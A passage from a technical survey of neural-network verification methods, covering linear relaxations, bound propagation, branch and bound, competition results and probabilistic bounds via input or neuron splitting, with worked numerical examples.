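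The guarantee of Kofnov and colleagues requires noise within a bounded box, so Gaussian noise again requires a confidence region, but the region now loosens the bound very little. With 100 standard Gaussian inputs, the box with every coordinate between $-6$ and $6$ excludes a probability of only $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A worst-case verifier would find outputs as high as 600 in this box. A method that keeps track of the distribution within the box gives those outputs their true, negligible probability and adds only $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to its bound.

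### The functional Lagrangian

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, keep part of the distribution without tracking all of it. Let $Y$ be the output, and let $v(y)$ be 1 if $y$ violates the specification and 0 otherwise. For any function $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(Y) - \lambda(Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda(Y) \;\le\; \max_y\big(v(y) - \lambda(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda(Y).$$

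The first term is a worst-case problem, and the second is an average over the noise. If $\lambda$ is constant, the bound depends only on the worst case. If $\lambda = v$, the bound is exact, but the average is the violation probability itself. The aim is to choose a $\lambda$ between these extremes that makes both terms manageable.

In the running example, let $\lambda(y) = e^{\theta(y - c)}$ with $\theta > 0$. This is never below $v(y)$, so the first term is at most zero. The inputs are independent, which makes the second term easy:

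$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) \;\le\; e^{-\theta c}\Big(\tfrac12 + e^{\theta^2/2}\,\Phi(\theta)\Big)^n.$$

For 100 inputs and $c = 60$, the best choice is $\theta \approx 0.47$, which gives a bound of 0.0063. This is nine times the true probability, but the largest safe ball gave a bound of practically 1. At the 99% level, the formula certifies $c = 59$, close to the true threshold of 54. For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, it gives a bound of 0.125, slightly worse than the ball's.

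In a deep network, the expectation of such an exponential at the output is as hard to compute as the violation probability. Berrada and colleagues therefore use one function per layer. Writing $h_k$ for the $k$-th layer and $X_k$ for its input, their bound for a network without internal randomness becomes

$$\max_y\big(v(y) - \lambda_K(y)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_x\big(\lambda_{k+1}(h_k(x)) - \lambda_k(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda_1(h_0(X_0)).$$

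The added terms cancel along the true path through the network, so the bound is valid for every choice of functions. Each maximum involves only one layer. A gradient method then adjusts the functions to lower the total. The result is valid even if these functions are not the best ones, as long as the last evaluation uses a sound upper bound on every maximum. The method is named after Lagrange multipliers, which are numbers in ordinary optimisation but functions here.

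The framework also covers random weights, and the last term can be a maximum over a family of noise distributions. Berrada and colleagues illustrate it with a variable $X_1$ between 0 and 1, for which they bound the expectation of $e^{-X_1}$. They report that a linear $\lambda$ lowers the bound from 1 to 0.37. This figure cannot be right, since $e^{-X_1}$ is at least 0.37 and equals it only at $X_1 = 1$. The calculation uses the mean of a normal distribution before it is cut off at 0 and 1, an error that does not affect the theorem. With the correct mean of 0.54, the linear $\lambda$ gives a bound of 0.66, and the exact expectation is 0.61.

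Berrada and colleagues tested noisy inputs on a network trained on handwritten digits that should report low confidence on unfamiliar images. The noise could shift each pixel by at most 0.04. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. A worst-case method guaranteed an AUC of at least 5.4%. Linear functions, which use only the mean of the noise, raised this guarantee to 5.6%, and adding an exponential function at the first layer raised it to 23.2%. This is a large gain, but the guarantee is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

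The experiment also required the noise to have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. This condition adds no restriction, because any noise with mean zero and a range of ±0.04 satisfies it even with a standard deviation of 0.04. The improvement must therefore come from the assumptions that the noise has mean zero and is independent across pixels. These let the shifts cancel, which a worst-case method cannot take into account.

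The functional Lagrangian is sound, but like the method of Kofnov and colleagues, it needs bounded inputs. A user with Gaussian noise must therefore cut off the tails and add their probability. The results also depend heavily on the range the verifier can prove for each neuron, because the maxima are taken over those ranges. With linear functions and no randomness, the functional Lagrangian reduces to the dual of the standard linear relaxation of a ReLU network.

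## Linear relaxations of the network

A confidence region turns the question about random noise into a worst-case question, and the functional Lagrangian requires an upper bound on a maximum for every layer. Both depend on a method that bounds a network's values over a whole set of inputs. The exact problem is NP-hard, so most verifiers use relaxations.

### From exact equations to a larger convex set

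Let $z$ be the value that enters a ReLU, called its pre-activation, and $y = \max(0, z)$ the value that leaves it. The worst-case margin is the minimum of $m$ over all combinations of inputs, pre-activations and ReLU outputs that satisfy the network's equations, with the input in the chosen set. Let $S$ be the set of these combinations. It is generally not convex, because the graph of a ReLU has a bend in it. A convex relaxation replaces $S$ with a convex set $C$ that contains it. Minimising over more points can only lower the result:

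$$\min_{C} m \;\le\; \min_{S} m.$$

If the left side is positive, no input in the set violates the specification. This bound is sound however crude $C$ is. If the left side is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the minimum may lie at a point that no real input produces. The left side is practical to compute because $C$ is convex, so any local minimum of a linear function over it is also the global minimum. The difference between the two sides is the relaxation gap.

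Interval arithmetic is the relaxation that takes the least computation. It gives every value in the network a range $[l, u]$ and computes the ranges layer by layer. It calculates the lower end of a weighted sum from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$. Computing all the ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

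Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the dependence between neurons that share inputs. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$, so it never exceeds 1 on $[-1, 1]$, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 because each neuron can reach 1 on its own. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### The triangle relaxation

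Suppose that a neuron is unstable, with $l < 0 < u$. Between $l$ and $u$, the graph of the ReLU runs from $(l, 0)$ along the axis to $(0, 0)$ and then up to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three corners. The two lower sides are the two pieces of the ReLU, and the upper side is the straight line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

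The triangle is tallest at $z = 0$, where it allows outputs up to $-ul/(u-l)$ although the true output is zero. A stable neuron needs no relaxation because its output is either $z$ or 0. All the constraints are linear, so if the input set has flat faces, minimising the margin is a linear program.

In the $|x|$ example, the upper sides are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1, so the triangle relaxation gives an exact upper bound. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because the triangle constraints still refer to the shared input $x$.

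The triangle depends on $l$ and $u$, so a verifier must compute them first. It treats each pre-activation as the output of a shorter network and bounds it from below and above with the same relaxation. Loose ranges in early layers give larger triangles, which loosen the ranges in later layers.

Now take the running example on a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. Every input ranges over $[-r, r]$, so intervals bound each ReLU by $r$ and their sum by $nr$. The triangle gives $y_i \le (x_i + r)/2$. The coordinates of a point in the ball sum to at most $\sqrt n\, r$, and therefore

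$$f(x) \;\le\; \frac{nr}{2} + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n x_i \;\le\; \frac{(n + \sqrt n)\, r}{2}.$$

The true maximum is $\sqrt n\, r$. Combined with a Gaussian confidence region, the three values give these results:

| Method | Maximum of $f$ on the ball | Bound on the violation probability, $n = 2$, $c = 3$ | Threshold certified at 99%, $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $nr$ | 0.325 | 1165 |
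| Triangle | $(n + \sqrt n)\,r/2$ | 0.214 | 641 |
| Exact verifier | $\sqrt n\, r$ | 0.105 | 116.5 |

For 100 inputs, the triangle relaxation overestimates the maximum by a factor of 5.5. The overestimate comes entirely from the ranges $[-r, r]$, which describe a box around the ball. The corners of the box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, and $f$ reaches $nr$ at one of them. A confidence region that is itself a box avoids this overestimate. Plain interval arithmetic on the one-sided box from the previous section certifies a threshold of 372, well below the 641 that the triangle relaxation certifies on the ball. The best choice of region therefore depends on the relaxation.

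### Bound propagation

Computing every range with the triangle relaxation requires solving two optimisation problems per neuron, which is too slow for large networks. CROWN and DeepPoly, published in 2018 and 2019, avoid solving these problems by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each neuron. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line is $y = \alpha z$, which is a valid lower bound for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both methods use slope 1 if $u > -l$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.

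The method then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the outputs $y$ of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each $y_j$ by its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the pre-activations that never exceeds the margin.
3. Each pre-activation is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute it, and repeat step 2 for that layer.
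4. At the input, this leaves a linear function $a \cdot x + d$ that lies below the margin on the whole input set. On a ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, its minimum is $a \cdot x_0 + d - r\,\|a\|_2$. On a box that extends $r$ in every direction, the last term becomes $r$ times the sum of the absolute values $|a_i|$.

In the running example, the margin $c - \sum_i y_i$ has only negative coefficients, so step 2 uses the upper lines. Every entry of the vector $a$ is $-\tfrac12$, so its length is $\sqrt n/2$. The bound is $c - (n + \sqrt n)\,r/2$, the same as from the full triangle. In deeper networks, bound propagation usually gives a looser bound than the triangle, because the triangle has two lower sides and bound propagation replaces them with a single line.

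The choice of lower slope can greatly affect the bound. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ has minimum 0 on $[-1, 1]$. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of $-\tfrac12$, but slope $\tfrac12$ gives exactly 0. The refinement α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound even if the search stops early.

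Once all the ranges are known, bounding a margin takes one backward pass through the network. Finding the ranges takes most of the computation, because each neuron needs one backward pass for $l$ and another for $u$ through the layers before it. Those layers make up about half the network on average, so the total is roughly one full pass per neuron, or about ten thousand full passes for five hidden layers of 2048 ReLUs. Graphics processors handle them efficiently because the passes for a whole layer combine into a few large matrix products. α-CROWN repeats the calculation at every step of its search.

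### The convex relaxation barrier

A better choice of lines can tighten the bounds from bound propagation, but not beyond those of the full triangle relaxation. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies all methods that relax each neuron separately over its own range $[l, u]$. For ReLU networks, the triangle is the tightest such relaxation, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than its linear program.

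Salman and colleagues also proved that duality does not avoid this limit. A dual method keeps the exact, nonconvex equations but penalizes violations of them, and it chooses the penalty weights that give the best bound. With linear penalties and the same ranges, the best dual bound equals the triangle relaxation's, even though that relaxation discards the exact equations from the start.

The theorem does not give the size of the gap between the triangle relaxation and the exact answer. To measure it, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives the robust error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some perturbation within the radius. The fast method is Eric Wong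 and Zico Kolter's form of bound propagation. The exact solver had one hour per problem, so its result in two rows is only a range.

| Training and radius per pixel | Exact solver | Upper bound, full triangle | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Trained to lower the fast method's bound, 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

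For the first two networks, even the best single-neuron bound is almost twice the highest value that the exact solver could not rule out. The gap nearly disappears for the third network, whose training objective included the relaxation. But that network is less accurate on clean images, with an error of 4.09% against 2.05% for standard training. Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not prevent anyone from training a verifiable network. It matters most when verifying a network that already exists.

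### Constraints that link several neurons

A network with two neurons shows what the triangles leave out. Let $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The sum $y_1 + y_2$ is at most 2. Each pre-activation ranges over $[-2, 2]$, so intervals give 4. The triangles give

$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + 2}{2} + \frac{z_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

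This time the input set is a box and the ranges are exact, yet the triangle still overestimates the maximum. The reason is that $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot both be large, since $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. A multi-neuron constraint includes this information. For any ReLU, $y - z/2$ equals $|z|/2$, and so

$$\Big(y_1 - \frac{z_1}{2}\Big) + \Big(y_2 - \frac{z_2}{2}\Big) \;\le\; 1.$$

The triangles only bound each bracket by 1, so the brackets can sum to 2. Adding the joint constraint lowers the bound on $y_1 + y_2$ to the true value of 2.

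*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but overcomes the barrier by using the ranges of all the values that feed a neuron instead of only the range of their weighted sum. In the example, this gives $y_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$, which again add up to $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$. Cutting planes are more general. A cutting plane is any linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate, and it can link neurons in different layers. All these techniques drop the barrier's assumption that a verifier relaxes each neuron separately and over only its own range.

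Joint constraints are difficult to use because the number of possible constraints grows quickly with the number of neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider inequalities like the joint constraint above, in which each chosen neuron has coefficient $-1$, 0 or 1. Two neurons give 4 combinations of coefficients, three give 20 and four give 72. Their method therefore picks only two or three neurons from one layer, using a score to estimate where the single-neuron bounds are weakest. It tightens each inequality by checking every on-off combination of the chosen neurons and keeping the weakest resulting bound, which is valid for every combination.

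They added this step to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness queries about small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou alone solved 202. Adding constraints on a few selected neurons raised this to 301, but adding them on nearly all neurons lowered it to 94 because computing the constraints took too long. The gain varied widely between networks. The number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, but only from 26 to 29 on one with 14 layers of 28. All three versions run inside Marabou, so the experiment does not show how the method compares with the fastest verifiers.

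### Branch and bound

When a relaxation is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem in two on an unstable neuron. One subproblem adds the constraint $z \ge 0$, so $y = z$, and the other adds $z \le 0$, so $y = 0$. Neither needs the triangle for that neuron. The verifier bounds both subproblems, discards any whose bound proves the specification, and splits the rest on another neuron. Once a subproblem fixes every unstable neuron, its description of the network is exact, so the procedure always reaches an answer given enough time.

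Suppose the requirement in the two-neuron example is $y_1 + y_2 \le 2.5$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, which is too loose to prove it. Splitting on the sign of $z_1$ lowers the bound to 2 when $z_1 \le 0$, which proves the requirement in that case, but the bound is still 3 when $z_1 \ge 0$. Splitting this second case on the sign of $z_2$ gives two subproblems, each with a bound of 2, and completes the proof after five bound computations.

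Bound propagation cannot directly use a constraint such as $z_j \ge 0$, so the β-CROWN method adds it through a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Where the constraint holds, $m - \beta z_j$ is at most the margin $m$, so a lower bound on $m - \beta z_j$ is also a lower bound on $m$. The method then adjusts $\beta$ together with the slopes to maximize the bound.

The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially. In the running example with $n = 100$, suppose we want to prove $f(x) \le 12r$ on the ball, where the true maximum is $10r$. With $i$ neurons fixed on and $s$ neurons not yet fixed, the triangle's bound is

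$$r\left(\frac s2 + \sqrt{i + \frac s4}\right).$$

This exceeds $12r$ whenever $s$ is 20 or more. Every path must therefore fix at least 81 neurons, so the search tree has at least $2^{81}$ leaves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality proves the same statement in one line. Branching is effective when a few neurons cause most of the looseness, but impractical when a hundred contribute equally.

Trained networks are often easier to verify. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees of the verifier α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers and report sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems. Because a split almost always improved the bound, they could fix several neurons at once and skip the subproblems in between, which cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

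A verifier can also reuse work across a series of related queries, as in the search for the largest safe confidence region. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store the combinations of on-off choices that a verifier has already ruled out. A combination that allows no violation in one region allows none in any smaller region inside it, so the verifier can skip that combination when the region shrinks. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

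### What current verifiers achieve

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes and multipliers together and adds cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact integer-programming solver.

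It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved, and PyRAT came third by score with 2,679. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The competition also included a deliberately simple program that searches for violations with a gradient-based attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 1,007 violations, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the simple program counted as a participant in 17 benchmarks and the winner in 24, but they suggest that branching and cutting planes matter mainly for proofs.

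Some problems remain hard even for networks trained to be verifiable. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and about 5% timed out. The share was 14% for a wide CIFAR-10 network. This network was more accurate on clean images than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%) but had lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The undecided images could account for the whole difference in certified accuracy.

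A sound method also needs correct software. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Keeping the shape of a ball

Most robustness benchmarks let each pixel vary within its own interval, so the input set is a box. For Gaussian noise, the input set should instead be a ball or an ellipsoid, and bound propagation performs much worse on these shapes. The running example shows why, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem.

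The first affine layer turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. α-CROWN encloses it in a box. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, also uses an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which fits badly if the true one is long, thin and tilted. Affine-image propagation instead keeps the constraint that $z = Wx + b$ for some $x$ in the original ball, which describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers it uses an approximation of the previous layer's outputs in place of the ball, so earlier errors carry over. The linear bounds on the ReLUs then need to hold only on this smaller set. Finding the best such bounds would require a computationally demanding condition on a large matrix, so Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter one that can be checked row by row.

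The table gives certified accuracy on four convolutional networks, with an upper limit from an attack. Radii are Euclidean, and "best earlier method" includes verifiers that use branch and bound.

| Network and radius | Upper limit | α-CROWN | Best earlier method | Affine-image propagation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
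| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 49% |

Without branching, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks, while β-CROWN took more than 100. The gains are much smaller, 2 to 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN, on networks trained to limit how much each layer can stretch its input.

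The certified balls are still small compared with ordinary noise. A ball that holds 99% of the Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a radius of about $57\sigma$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 32/255 therefore covers noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0022, about half the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values.

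## Guaranteed probability bounds from linear relaxations and input splitting

Bound propagation produces a linear function that lies below the margin on the whole input set. A worst-case verifier uses only the minimum of this function, which is often reached at a point where random noise almost never lands. But the distribution of a linear function of the noise is often easy to compute, and it gives an upper bound on the violation probability.

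### Treating the linear bound as a random variable

*PROVEN* is based on this idea. Suppose that $a \cdot x + d \le m(x)$ for every $x$ in a set $D$. If the noisy input $X$ lies in $D$ and violates the specification, then $a \cdot X + d$ is negative as well. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}\big(m(X) < 0\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(a \cdot X + d < 0\big) + \mathbb{P}(X \notin D).$$

The first term concerns a weighted sum of the noisy inputs. Weng and colleagues give three ways to evaluate it:

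- If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the sum is Gaussian too, and the term equals $\Phi\big(-\mu/\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}\big)$, where $\mu = a \cdot x_0 + d$ is the value of the linear function at the clean input.
- If the coordinates are independent and there are only a few, a computer can convolve their densities.
- If there are many independent coordinates, each symmetric around its mean and never more than $\varepsilon$ from it, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the term by $\exp\big(-\mu^2/(2\varepsilon^2 \|a\|_2^2)\big)$ for $\mu \ge 0$.

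In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the upper lines $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) \le (x_i + 2)/2$ hold on the box where both $|x_i| \le 2$. Adding them gives $f(x) \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 2$, so a violation inside the box requires $x_1 + x_2 > 2$, which has probability $Q(\sqrt2) = 0.079$. The noise leaves the box with probability 0.089, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.168. No other half-width gives a noticeably better bound, because a smaller box excludes more of the noise and a larger one raises the upper lines.

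The probability of leaving the box cannot be ignored. With $|x_i| \le 1$, the lines permit a violation only when $x_1 + x_2 > 4$, which has probability 0.0023, far below the true violation probability of 0.018. The theorem of Weng and colleagues assumes that the input stays within the set on which the linear bounds hold, so a user with unbounded Gaussian noise has to add the probability of leaving that set.

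The bound of 0.168 is better than the 0.214 from a worst-case triangle relaxation on a Gaussian ball, but worse than the 0.105 from an exact verifier on the same ball. With 100 inputs, the method certifies a threshold of about 211 at the 99% level, compared with 641 for the triangle relaxation on the ball and a true value of about 54. The random sum contributes only 15 of the 211 and the constants in the upper lines contribute the other 196, so most of the remaining error is due to the relaxation.

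A linear upper bound on the margin gives a lower bound on the violation probability. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$ everywhere, every input with $x_1 + x_2 > 3$ is a violation, so the probability is at least 0.017. This bound is almost exact, but it depends on choosing slope 1 for the lower lines. Slope 0 gives the trivial bound of zero, and slope $\tfrac12$ gives only 0.00001. CROWN's predecessor Fast-Lin would use slope $\tfrac12$ here because it draws its upper and lower lines parallel.

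For bounded noise, probabilistic verification can certify more than worst-case verification because the noise in different coordinates partly cancels. Worst-case verification requires a margin $\mu \ge \varepsilon \|a\|_1$, while a violation probability of $10^{-4}$ requires only $\mu \ge 4.3\,\varepsilon \|a\|_2$. If all entries of $a$ have the same size, $\|a\|_1$ is $\sqrt n$ times $\|a\|_2$, or 28 times for an MNIST image, so the required margin is 6.5 times smaller. The measured gains are lower. At 99.99% probability, Weng and colleagues report certified radii up to about 1.8 times those of CROWN, and 3.5 times those of CNN-Cert, a related method for convolutional networks. The gain is reduced because the entries of $a$ differ in size and the linear bounds become looser as the radius grows.

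The probability calculation adds almost no computation to bound propagation, but *PROVEN* has no way to improve an inconclusive result.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

The triangle around a ReLU shrinks when the range of its input shrinks, so cutting the input space into smaller pieces makes the linear bounds tighter. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use this to compute an interval $[L, U]$ for the probability of meeting the specification:

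1. Start with a single box, the whole input space, and with $L = 0$ and $U = 1$.
2. Select the most probable undecided boxes, as many as the hardware can process at once.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin over each selected box, using CROWN.
4. If the lower bound is at least zero, the box is safe, so add its probability to $L$. If the upper bound is negative, the box is unsafe, so subtract its probability from $U$. Remove the decided boxes.
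5. Stop if $[L, U]$ settles the question. Otherwise cut each remaining selected box in two along one input and return to step 2.

The algorithm selects the most probable boxes because deciding them would narrow the interval most. Boxes may be unbounded, so Gaussian noise needs no separate confidence region. The algorithm first cuts an unbounded input at zero, then cuts the positive side at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The tails soon become so improbable that the algorithm leaves them until last.

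The simplest way to choose which input to cut is to pick the one with the longest side. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues instead tried a cut along each input, bounded the resulting halves with fast interval arithmetic, and kept the cut that looked most promising.

The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities add up. Bound propagation never gives a false bound, so every box counted in $L$ contains only inputs that meet the specification, and every box subtracted from $U$ contains only inputs that violate it. The true probability therefore lies between $L$ and $U$ after every round, which makes the method sound and lets a user stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in these sums, although they note that the method could be extended to do so.

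Completeness, the guarantee of an eventual answer, needs further conditions. The bounds on a box must approach the true margin as the box shrinks, which Boetius and colleagues prove for CROWN on ReLU networks. The algorithm must also keep splitting along every input dimension and eventually process every box with positive probability. Any input with a nonzero margin then ends up in a box small enough to decide. The algorithm may still never finish in two cases. If the margin is exactly zero on a region with positive probability, slightly loose bounds may never decide the boxes there. If the true probability equals the required level exactly, the probability bounds can keep tightening around that level without showing whether the requirement is met. In both cases, a slightly stricter requirement avoids the problem.

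The rule that performed best in the experiments violates the condition on cutting, because it can go on forever without cutting along some input. Periodically cutting the longest side restores the guarantee, with similar running times.

The method needs the exact probability of each box. For independent inputs, this is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, so the method works with any distribution that has a computable distribution function, including uniform, Gaussian and most discrete distributions. It also works with mixtures of these distributions and with Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional ones. Correlated Gaussian noise needs a change of coordinates, as in the method of Li and colleagues. The map from independent coordinates to correlated ones becomes an extra first layer of the network.

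### How the number of boxes grows

In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the boxes with both inputs negative are safe because the output is zero. We cut the quadrant where both inputs are positive into unit squares. A square is safe if the coordinates of its upper right corner add up to at most 3, and unsafe if those of its lower left corner add up to at least 3 (the corner itself has probability zero). Three squares remain undecided, and the violation probability lies between 0.009 and 0.042. Halving the width of the squares leaves six undecided and narrows the interval to between 0.012 and 0.027.

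Halving the side thus halves the width of the interval and doubles the number of undecided boxes. With $n$ inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has $n - 1$ dimensions, so halving the side multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{n-1}$. An interval of width $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{\,n-1}$$

boxes, apart from a factor that depends on the shape of the boundary and the noise. Ten times the precision takes about ten times as many boxes for two inputs, but ten thousand times as many for five.

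For 100 inputs and $c = 60$, no division into boxes is practical. The most probable safe box is the one where every $x_i$ is at most 0.6, and its probability is $\Phi(0.6)^{100}$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$. Certifying a probability of 99% would therefore take at least $8 \times 10^{13}$ boxes.

The interval narrows slowly on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. The table gives bounds on the share of inputs that violate one of the standard specifications under uniform noise. A faster, parallel version of Marzari and colleagues' counter produced the exact values and ran on more powerful hardware.

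| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

If running time is proportional to the number of boxes, running sixty times as long should narrow the interval by a factor of $60^{1/4}$, or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the interval narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for the first and third networks and 7.4 for the second. The early bounds are still useful. For two of the three networks, the sound upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the upper bound a randomised counter gave at 99.9% confidence after about a minute.

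Boetius and colleagues also repeated a robustness experiment first run with SpaceScanner, a tool by Hayes Converse and colleagues that divides the input space into polytopes. For 25 reference inputs to an ACAS Xu network, they bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs. Each problem took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most, while Converse and colleagues reported a mean of 33 minutes on better hardware. The reference inputs differed because the original data are not public. The noise affected only two of the five input variables, which keeps the number of boxes small.

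The algorithm can also verify conditions that combine several probabilities, such as demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision to be at least, say, 80% of the advantaged group's. It bounds the four probabilities in this ratio in parallel and combines the bounds using interval arithmetic. An earlier tool, FairSquare, also divides the input space into boxes, but finds them with a slower logical solver. On FairSquare's own benchmark, the new algorithm solved four more problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. On problems both tools solved, it took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. The networks in this benchmark have two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons.

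To find the limits of their method, Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome. Its networks use US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to verify demographic parity between the sexes. The eight versions use from one to eight input variables, such as age, education and working hours. All the variables are discrete, so a program can also check every combination of values, of which there are 2 for one variable, 38,000 for four and 2.4 billion for eight. Checking every combination was faster for up to three variables, and splitting was faster beyond that. Splitting verified the seven-variable version in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit on eight variables. These runs used a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

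With four variables, the solving time hardly changed between a network of ten hidden neurons and one of 10,000. The number of boxes depends on how complicated the boundary between the two decisions is, and a larger network doesn't necessarily have a more complicated boundary. But Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so the result may not hold where the extra neurons are useful.

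### Splitting on the signs of neurons

The best worst-case verifiers split on unstable neurons instead of inputs. Splitting on neurons is harder with random noise because the resulting pieces are polytopes, whose probabilities generally have no formula. *BaB-prob*, by Wang and Tsiotras, nevertheless splits on neurons.

Each branch in *BaB-prob* fixes some neurons as on and others as off. The branch contributes the probability that the specification holds and all the fixed neurons have the required signs. Bound propagation gives lower and upper linear functions for the margin and for each fixed neuron's pre-activation. Replacing the conditions with stricter linear ones gives a lower bound on the branch's contribution, and replacing them with looser linear ones gives an upper bound. The algorithm adds up these bounds over all branches. If the totals are inconclusive, it splits the branch with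 the widest gap between its bounds on an unstable neuron. As in worst-case branch and bound, the bounds are exact for a branch without unstable neurons, so the algorithm always finishes.

In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, we use the box where both $|x_i| \le 4$, which the noise leaves with probability 0.00013. Before any split, the upper lines give $f(x) \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 4$, so a violation requires $x_1 + x_2 > -2$, and the bound on its probability is 0.92. We then split on the sign of $x_1$. If $x_1$ is negative, a violation requires $x_2 > 2$, which contributes 0.011. If $x_1$ is positive, it requires $2x_1 + x_2 > 2$, which contributes 0.184, so the bound falls to 0.195. Splitting both branches on the sign of $x_2$ gives four regions on which the network is linear, so the total is the true value of 0.018, apart from the tiny probability of leaving the box.

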